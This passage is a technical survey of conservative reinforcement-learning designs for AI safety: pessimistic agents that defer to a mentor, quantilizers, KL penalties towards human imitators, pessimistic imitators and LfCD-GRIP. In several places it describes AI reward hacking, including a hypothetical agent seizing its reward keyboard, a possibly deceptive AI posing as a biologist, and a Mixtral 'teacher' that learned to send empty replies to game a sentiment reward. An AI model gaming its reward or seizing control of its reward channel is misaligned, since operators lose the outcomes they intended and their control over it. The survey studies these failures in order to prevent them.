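This caution also stops the agent from learning when caution is unnecessary. Suppose the agent takes the familiar action a thousand times and receives 0.6 each time. All three models predicted this, so their weights are still 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If the new action is safe, then for as long as the agent runs, it earns 0.3 less per step than it could. It will not try the new action even once, because with a discount factor of 0.99, one trial followed by a return to the familiar action has a worst-case value of $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$, which is less than 0.6.

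An untried action may lead to high or low reward forever, and without further assumptions an agent cannot tell which. Plaut and colleagues call this general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

In this example, a single successful trial of the new action would rule out model B and raise A's weight to $0.90/0.92$, or about 0.978. The agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would then take the new action every time, but someone else has to make the trial first. Indirect evidence could also lower B's weight, though only if B's predictions differ from those of the other models on something besides the new action.

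### Handing the decision to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the next action in its place. The mentor does not inspect or approve the agent's plans.

To decide when to defer, the agent keeps a second set of weights over mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. At each step it samples one mentor-model and one world-model according to their weights and calculates $X$, the value of following that mentor in that world. It compares this with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and draws a positive random number $Z$, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, meaning that every policy available to it has a worst-case value of zero.

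In the example with $\beta = 0.95$, $Y$ is 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure that its mentor would take the new action. It draws model A or C 92% of the time, which makes $X$ equal to 0.9, and $Z$ is smaller than $X - Y = 0.3$ with probability 15%. The agent therefore defers on about 14% of steps, and the mentor will soon try the new action. If the agent is instead sure that its mentor would take the familiar action, $X$ is never more than 0.6, so the agent never defers and the new action stays untried.

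So the mentor solves the Heaven or Hell problem only for actions that the mentor might take. The mentor also takes the risk of trying a new action first. If the action is as bad as model B predicts, the mentor causes the disaster instead of the agent. This is an improvement if the mentor knows more than the agent about what is dangerous, but it helps little with actions that neither of them understands.

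Other designs have a person watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter point out that the person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust the same person never to carry it out.

### At least as good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. For both, they assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$ is among its mentor-models, each with positive initial weight. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some small positive number, so that $Y = 0$ happens only finitely often.

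By the first result, the value of the agent's policy at least approaches that of the mentor's. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\ \Big[ V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \Big] \ge 0$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. By the second, the probability of deferring at any given step goes to zero. The agent defers when the mentor might do much better than its own worst case, and the proof shows that this possible advantage disappears over time. A vanishing probability does not mean that the queries stop altogether. If it fell as $1/t$, for example, the total number of queries would still grow without limit.

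Neither theorem bounds how long any of this will take. Cohen and Hutter explain that an agent's total loss cannot be bounded in fully general environments, because some contain traps that no agent could foresee.

The agent does at least as well as its mentor, and nothing in the proofs prevents it from doing better. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that in the long run the pessimistic agent picks heads more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1. Even extreme pessimism therefore does not make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, as they had wondered it might.

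But this is the easiest kind of improvement. The mentor has already chosen heads many times, so the agent can do better just by choosing tails less often. No theorem in the paper shows an agent overtaking its mentor by doing something new.

Plaut and colleagues criticise this kind of guarantee because both values in the formula start from the agent's own history. If the agent has already driven into a ravine, the formula compares it with a mentor who takes over at the bottom. An agent that has entered Hell therefore counts as successful, because every action is equally bad from then on. The criticism is right about the performance results, so Cohen and Hutter's paper needs a third theorem to protect against disaster.

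### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

Let $E$ be any event, such as the first time a delivery robot drives into a river. The theorem concerns the agent's whole lifetime. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never takes an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. If $E$ ever happens, it is because the mentor chose the action. Here $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent gives the true world-model at the start, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability.

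The proof uses $\mu_E$, an altered copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can favour one model over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. The copy therefore keeps a reasonable weight if the true model does.

Unlucky observations can reduce the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction. For example, the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most 1%. A high enough $\beta$ will therefore probably keep the copy in the top set permanently. Any plan that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, like the new action under model B. The agent will choose a plan with a better worst case, or defer if there is none.

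This works even if nobody has described $E$ or thought of it. The agent's world-models include every one that a program can compute within some limit on time and memory, so the copy is already among them. The designers only have to assume that a program within slightly tighter limits could detect $E$ when it happens. Cohen's forum post announcing the paper, which has the same title and is signed michaelcohen (2020), gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an event to which the theorem might apply.

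The guarantee covers events that an action causes immediately, but it may not cover delayed effects. Taking an action that will probably cause $E$ next year is itself an event, but recognising it requires predicting the future, which may take more computation than the limits allow. The guarantee also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor drives the robot into a river once, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid doing so again. Finally, the copy assigns zero reward to the event whether it is good or bad, so the agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease.

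Cohen and Hutter also show that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that such an agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to zero, provided a program within the limits can recognise such actions.

### How high β has to be

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ in the theorem is the starting weight of the altered copy, so the theorem limits the chance of failure to $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$. If that weight is one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the limit is 10,000, which does not constrain a probability.

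Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, so that the true model has gained a lot of weight by the time the agent takes over. This raises $w(\mu)$ but leaves $c_E$ unchanged until $E$ happens. Under a common choice of starting weights, each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's weight. If describing $E$ adds only 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, $c_E$ is about one in a million.

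The same arithmetic determines which events count as unprecedented. Every delivery is the first with its exact date, weather and parcel, so an agent that gave weight to every such novelty could never act. A given $\beta$ protects reliably only against events whose copies weigh more than $1-\beta$. Under these starting weights, those are the events with short descriptions, so the agent is less protected against a catastrophe that takes a long program to describe than against a harmless novelty that takes a short one.

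In an informal appendix to the paper, Cohen and Hutter consider why anyone should prefer this agent to one that imitates the mentor. They concede that an imitator should also reach the mentor's level with fewer and fewer queries, and would mostly behave as the mentor does. They write that the value of their proposal depends on the agent significantly outperforming some mentors, and they have only informal arguments that it would. In one, they ask how often people overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. They hesitantly answer "very often", and a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit those patterns.

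This is plausible, but 99% is far below 0.99999999, so the argument that the agent would be useful and the theorem that it would be safe may require very different values of $\beta$. Cohen acknowledges in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident is safe. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, worried in a reply to Cohen that such an agent might always defer and be useless. The second performance theorem rules out constant deferral in the limit, but it gives no rate, so the agent could still defer for too long to be practical.

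Cohen thinks a moderate $\beta$ could prevent one important kind of failure. Suppose an agent has two theories about its reward, one in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximiser might seize the keyboard to find out which theory is right. A pessimistic agent with both theories in its top set would not, because seizing the keyboard would leave the operators very dissatisfied and so score badly under the first theory. Both theories would probably have substantial weight, so a moderate $\beta$ would be enough to include them. Cohen treats this argument with some suspicion, and says that in the spirit of pessimism readers should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

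### Versions that could run

Nobody could run the agent as defined, except with a very simple set of world-models. The paper includes an algorithm that approximates it by checking every possible future up to some horizon. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than $10^{414}$ futures. Cohen's post calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and suggests replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary, a second system that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan.

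*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests a related rule on a problem small enough to compute. The rule is a guardrail that blocks an action if any theory in a plausible set gives that action too high a probability of harm. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's rule, it assumes that someone has already specified what counts as harm. The test was a game with ten options, up to 25 turns and 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game.

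Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a large set of theories rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a very small set, the agent died often. Sets of intermediate size did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game favoured averaging because it drew the true theory from exactly the agent's starting distribution, whereas pessimism is meant for agents whose starting distribution may be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor might help.

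*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more modest design, a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If one model assigns 70% to going left and 30% to going right, and another assigns 90% and 10%, the imitator goes left with probability 70%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate this either. They suggest that training several networks and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

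Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. They assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. The agent asks its mentor for help in unfamiliar states and otherwise acts alone. They prove that both its average loss per step compared with the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero. In this comparison, the mentor starts from the same state as the agent and follows its own path, so an agent that drives into a ravine isn't compared with a mentor stuck there too.

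Guaranteeing a low average loss can take a lot of experience. The bound on average loss shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is weak if the mentor is poor. Plaut and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for a finite set of states and hypotheses. Her agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

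A capable mentor may be too expensive or may not exist. The follow-up *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. At each step, the agent can act, at the risk of an unlimited loss, or do nothing. If the inputs come independently from one distribution, a cautious agent can learn where acting is worthwhile, and its average loss goes to zero. But an agent that acts on the first step whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss. Plaut also proves that when every input is far from anything in the data, the agent cannot explore safely or bring its average loss to zero.

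## Staying close to what people would do

The pessimistic agent has to work out what could go wrong with each plan, which requires an infeasible search over world-models. Limiting how far the system's behaviour can move from a reference policy, usually an imitation of people, avoids that search. If people rarely do something disastrous, a system that stays close to them will rarely do it either, even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous. The learned reward only makes some of the things people might do more frequent.

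### Picking at random from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor devised a simple version, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks a reference policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximising agent.

Suppose a human dispatcher might write any of 1,000 delivery plans, all equally likely. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ scores the plans with the learned reward and picks one of the best ten at random. Each of those ten had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and now has a probability of 1 in 10, so it has become 100 times as likely. The other 990 plans never happen. In general, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy:

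$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

If one in 10,000 of the dispatcher's plans would wreck the robot, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will pick such a plan at most once in 100 times. That may still be far too often, but the bound holds even if the learned reward wrongly ranks those plans highest.

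Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm gives a higher expected reward. An agent more than $1/q$ times as likely as people to take some action would exceed the limit if that action caused all the harm. With every action's probability capped this way, the agent does best by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions to the cap and never taking the others.

Older proposals had an agent satisfice, meaning that it accepts any plan that is good enough. One objection is that such an agent might build a second agent that maximises, since this is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI points out that a quantilizer mostly avoids this problem, because people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser and a quantilizer does so at most $1/q$ times as often as people do.

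### When the guarantee holds

The bound covers harm but does not protect hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits what the designer wants into the reward the agent sees and a hidden part that nobody wrote down. Demonstrators may lose some of the hidden part, but at most $k$ on average. If the hidden part can only be zero or negative, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected visible reward minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

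Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the dispatcher's plans average 5 on the visible reward, with the best tenth averaging 8 and the best hundredth averaging 9. Copying the dispatcher guarantees $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Choosing only from the best tenth ($q = 0.1$) raises the guarantee to $8 - 1 = 7$, but choosing only from the best hundredth ($q = 0.01$) lowers it to $9 - 10 = -1$.

The guarantee disappears if ordinary actions have large hidden effects in both directions. If half of the dispatcher's plans do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm, the dispatcher does no net hidden harm. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might pick only from the harmful half and lose 100 every time. Its expected harm is double the dispatcher's, as the bound allows, but it has none of the benefits that offset the dispatcher's harm. Carey shows that plain imitation is the only strategy with any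 guarantee in this case. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a visible reward that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive to a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted time spent doing this as a hidden loss.

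Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the visible reward in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the real goal. Copying only the best 1% of the hopping demonstrations worked substantially better than copying all of them, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents learned from a limited set of recordings. Strict selection leaves very few of these, since the best 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four.

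The bound is also weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. For example, a trader might buy or sell each minute, with a reference policy that flips a fair coin. Quantilizing each decision with $q = 0.5$ makes no single choice more than twice as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of 20 choices about a million times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence, a bound on each step barely limits it. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but the agent then has to sample and score whole plans.

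### How much a quantilizer adds to its model

A designer can build an approximate quantilizer by training a generative model on human behaviour, drawing $1/q$ samples from it and keeping the one with the highest score. With 100 samples, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the samples.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. Drawing 100 samples takes 100 times as much computing as drawing one, but selects only about as strongly as 6.6 ($\log_2 100$) yes-or-no choices. The same computing might be better used for a larger model. The post also argues that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful makes it more dangerous to the same extent. Asking for rarer outputs might produce the work of an unusually capable biologist, or of a deceptive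 AI pretending to be one.

A reply to the post objects that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an agent that optimises without a generative model, not safer than the model itself, and only on tasks that need light filtering. This seems right, and the benefit depends on how often the model produces a solution. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts and we can recognise a solution, taking 100 samples raises the chance of success from 1% to 63%. The chance of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most one in 10,000, which is an acceptable risk for many purposes. But if the solution is itself a one-in-a-million output, finding it takes about a million samples, and the bound no longer limits the chance of disaster.

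So quantilizers help when good behaviour is uncommon among people but much more common than terrible behaviour. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* treats the design more as a theoretical tool than as something to build. A researcher commenting on the Forethought newsletter likewise regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Paying for distance

Most practical systems use a penalty instead of a cap. Training subtracts from the reward a charge proportional to the KL divergence between the system's policy and the reference policy:

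$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The coefficient $b$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. For a quantilizer, the ratio inside the logarithm is $1/q$ for every action it might take, so its divergence is $\ln(1/q)$. With $q = 0.01$, this is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

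The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple form. Let

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $b \ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimised policy therefore takes each action's reference probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

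Suppose people take a certain action one time in a million, and the learned reward for it is one point higher than for the action they take the rest of the time.

| Coefficient $b$ | Factor $e^{1/b}$ | Odds of the rare action | Its probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.022 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

Halving the coefficient changes the rare action from occasional to nearly certain. The odds are even at $b = 1/\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.072$. A mistake in the reward can have the same effect. At $b = 0.1$, if the reward wrongly scores the rare action two points higher instead of one, its odds are again 485 to 1. The penalty protects against a wrong reward only while the error is small compared with $b$ times the logarithm of the action's rarity. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would limit the action's probability to at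 most one in 10,000, whatever the error.

Two policies with the same KL divergence from human behavior can differ in how well they prevent disasters, because KL divergence is an average. A policy allowed 4.6 nats, the same as that quantilizer, could take the one-in-a-million action 38% of the time and otherwise behave exactly as people do. This flexibility is useful if the action is an excellent new route, but the quantilizer's cap is far better if the action is a disaster.

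KL divergence does rule out any action with a reference probability of zero, however high its reward, because taking it even occasionally would make the divergence infinite. Some other measures of distance lack this property. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let an agent move a tenth of its probability to an action no person would ever take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the learned reward gain probability, and these are the ones to worry about if that reward is wrong.

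### What the imitator cannot rule out

In practice, the reference policy is a model that predicts what a person would do, which makes that strict zero less reassuring than it would be if the policy were an actual person. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models came from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, and argued that the penalty becomes unreliable as agents get more capable.

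They first point out that the direction of the divergence matters. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, which mainly penalizes the imitator for missing things people do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button but the imitator presses it with probability 1%. This error adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence. A new policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

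In situations unlike its data, a careful imitator will often give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has no grounds for ruling them out. If the data has no examples of how the person behaves in an earthquake, a good predictor should spread its probability over many possible actions. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of those actions scores highest and make it common.

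Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each model has an altered copy that predicts the same actions until some unprecedented event $E$, and afterwards predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly. The copy and the original fit the data equally well until $E$ happens. If the alteration adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the imitator gives the copies at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total belief, and a policy that behaves as they predict has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

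Altered models also protected Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which held back when one of them predicted disaster after a new event. Here they have the opposite effect, because the imitator averages over its models instead of acting on the most pessimistic one. Altered models that predict reward-seeking after a new event therefore allow the agent to seek reward.

If the alteration took 20 bits, switching to nearly optimal reward-seeking would use at most 13.9 nats of the agent's allowed divergence from human behavior. The agent would use this amount only once, however long it continued afterwards. It could also imitate people faithfully until something new happened, leaving its whole allowance for that moment.

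More data helps surprisingly little. The bound depends on how long a description the new event needs, and simple events happen first, so those that remain need longer descriptions. But Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

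The theorem has limits. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and the part of $\Delta$ that encodes the target reward together with how well the imitator predicted the past is hard to estimate. The proof shows only that a nearly optimal policy that stays close to the imitator exists, and a real training run might not find it. Near-optimal reward is also dangerous only if the reward is wrong in a way that matters. A tight enough limit on divergence from the imitator over the agent's whole lifetime would still exclude the policy, though a designer would have trouble knowing how tight that is.

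### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. They had one copy play a student and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, with higher rewards for replies that a separate sentiment model rated more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments). The unmodified Mixtral model was the reference policy.

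They first tried the usual penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the sentiment model scored them as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several empty turns the reference model also assigned high probability to more of them. The teacher used some of the allowed divergence to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats,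 it could not make the conversation completely silent, but it used nearly all of the allowed divergence moving in that direction.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the untrained model | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against the untrained model | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
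| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

The judge usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They did not count such conversations, so this is an educated guess, but if it is right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it.

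Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, because behaviour can change completely early on even when the divergence per token is low.

The experiment was small, and the harm it showed was mild. It used one model and one crude reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. Silence scored well because of a quirk in the sentiment model, so the result does not confirm the theorem's claim that optimal behaviour tends to be simple. It does support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce a simple, unhuman pattern with only a small KL divergence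 from an imitator. Cohen and colleagues think this helps to explain why true reward tends to fall as training moves a model away from its starting point.

### References that are too sure of themselves

An imitator can also be too certain where it has no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied robots that start from expert demonstrations and improve by practice. A common method trains a neural network to predict the expert's average action in each state and how much the expert's actions vary around it. The network predicted a small but sensible variance near the demonstrations, but almost zero variance elsewhere, where its uncertainty should have been high. Training rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations, so nothing keeps the predicted variance high in other states.

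If the reference policy and the learner are bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their average actions differ by $d$, the divergence between them is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. When $d$ is 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 50 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.05. The penalty then pulls the learner towards the reference policy's prediction in states where that prediction is a poor guess. The training signal grows as $1/\sigma^2$, which also makes learning slow and unstable.

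This failure undermines the main reason for staying close to a reference policy. A robot held to a confident guess in an unfamiliar state is not doing what people would do there, and it may behave badly. Setting a minimum variance stops the numbers from exploding, but the variance still doesn't show where the reference policy lacks data. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They report that it significantly outperformed the best existing methods on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

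Their remedy suits a robot with a trustworthy reward, because a less certain reference leaves the robot free to improve. But it also loosens the constraint in the states where a learned reward has the least support, and Cohen and colleagues worry about that freedom. If the reward is untrustworthy, a designer would want the system to detect when the reference is uncertain and do something other than optimise.

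### An imitator that asks for help

The pessimistic imitator stays close to what people would do because it asks for help where plausible models of the person disagree. Cohen and colleagues propose using it as the reference policy in place of an ordinary imitator. They sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Suppose the person turns right 30% of the time according to one model and 10% according to another, equally plausible one. An ordinary imitator would average these to 20%, so a policy of always turning right would diverge from it by $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower figure, 10%, which raises the divergence to $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. If the person never turned right according to the second model, the policy would be forbidden.

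As long as the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, such as pressing the button that the ordinary imitator pressed 1% of the time.

A model is in the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A strong guarantee therefore needs a small $\alpha$ and, as with the pessimistic agent's $\beta$, a very large set of models. Many of them will disagree, so the imitator will often have to ask.

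The requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite total. A probability that fell as $t^{-0.4}$ would satisfy the theorem and still lead to roughly 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues also concede that any KL constraint strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability. They offer a way to reach "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not a "roadmap to A+ performance". The agent can still outperform people by doing more often what they already do well, as Cohen and Hutter's agent did with the coin. A new kind of action is harder, because some plausible model will probably predict that the person would never take it, and the agent then has to ask for help.

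## Improving only where the evidence supports it

People leave actions out for many reasons, but a limit on distance from human behaviour treats any action they rarely take as risky. The joystick operators that Li and colleagues studied never moved the robot arm along two axes at once because the joystick couldn't do it. An arm held close to their behaviour would stay slow even if everyone involved wanted it to be fast.

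An alternative is to make caution depend on uncertainty about the reward instead of on novelty. A system may then do something new if there is good evidence that people would want it, and should hold back otherwise. The difficulty is that the system needs a way to tell when it lacks such evidence.

### Why an earlier reward blocked shortcuts

Li and colleagues call their method LfCD-GRIP, for Learning from Constrained Demonstrations with Goal-proximity Reward InterPolation. It builds on *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (2021), in which Lee, Szot and colleagues trained a network to estimate progress towards a goal. If a demonstration reaches the goal after $T$ steps, the network learns to give the state at step $t$ the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1. With $\delta = 0.95$, the goal has a value of 1 and a state 20 steps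 away has a value of 0.36. The agent's reward for each step is the increase in this value. Since the reward depends only on states, the agent can use actions that the demonstrator could not.

The network also learns to give zero to the states the agent visits while practising. This stops it from assigning high values to states it has no evidence about, but it also penalises shortcuts.

In one of the LfCD-GRIP paper's tests, a demonstrator walks from the top left corner of a grid to the bottom right, along the top row and down the last column. It cannot move diagonally, so it needs 32 steps. The agent can, and its shortest route takes 24. Suppose this shortcut leaves the demonstrated path at the first step and rejoins it only at the goal. The agent then loses 0.19 on the first step, because the value falls from $0.95^{32}$ to zero. It receives nothing more until it reaches the goal, where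 it gains 1.

Without discounting, every route would earn the same total reward, which is the goal's value minus the starting value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrated route is worth 0.66 and the shortcut 0.60, because the shortcut's reward comes only at the end. The agent would therefore prefer the longer route even after finding the shorter one. If it explored the shortcut for a few steps and gave up, it would see only the loss.

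Penalizing the agent for every step did little to shorten its routes in a maze experiment by Li and colleagues. They tried penalties of three sizes, and the average route took between 111 and 119 steps, compared with 112 without a penalty and 101 with LfCD-GRIP. Such a penalty applies equally to useful and useless steps. In tasks that end when the agent fails, it also gives the agent an incentive to fail quickly.

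### How LfCD-GRIP scores a new route

LfCD-GRIP first trains the progress network on the demonstrations alone. Once the agent starts practising, LfCD-GRIP checks whether the network can reliably score each state the agent visits. It scores each state several times with dropout, which switches off a different random part of the network each time. If the scores agree closely, the network has probably learned from similar states. LfCD-GRIP treats a state's score as reliable if the variance across these runs is no higher than the highest variance at any demonstrated state.

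Next, it looks for stretches of the agent's own path that begin and end at trusted states, and fills in the values between them. If the two ends are $\rho_{\text{start}}$ and $\rho_{\text{end}}$ steps from the goal, according to the network, and the stretch takes $n$ steps, the state after $t$ of those steps gets the value

$$\hat f_t = \delta^{\,\rho_{\text{start}} + \frac{t}{n}(\rho_{\text{end}} - \rho_{\text{start}})}$$

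Suppose the agent leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and returns to it six steps later, at a state 8 steps from the goal. It has made 12 steps of progress in six, so each new state counts as two steps closer to the goal than the one before. With $\delta = 0.95$, the values rise smoothly from 0.36 to 0.66. In the grid example, the same calculation raises the worth of the whole shortcut from 0.60 to 0.70, above the 0.66 for the demonstrated route.

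Early in training, the network's values are too unreliable for this. LfCD-GRIP therefore starts by setting all the filled-in values to zero, then keeps more of them as training goes on, until it uses them all. When Li and colleagues removed this gradual unmasking in a task where a robot picks up an object, the agent became overconfident in its early guesses and never learned the task. States outside any trusted stretch keep a target of zero throughout training.

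The method depends heavily on the two ends of each stretch. Dropout shows whether a network's outputs agree, not whether they are correct. A network repeatedly trained to score a useless-looking state at zero may do so very consistently, even if the state lies on a good route.

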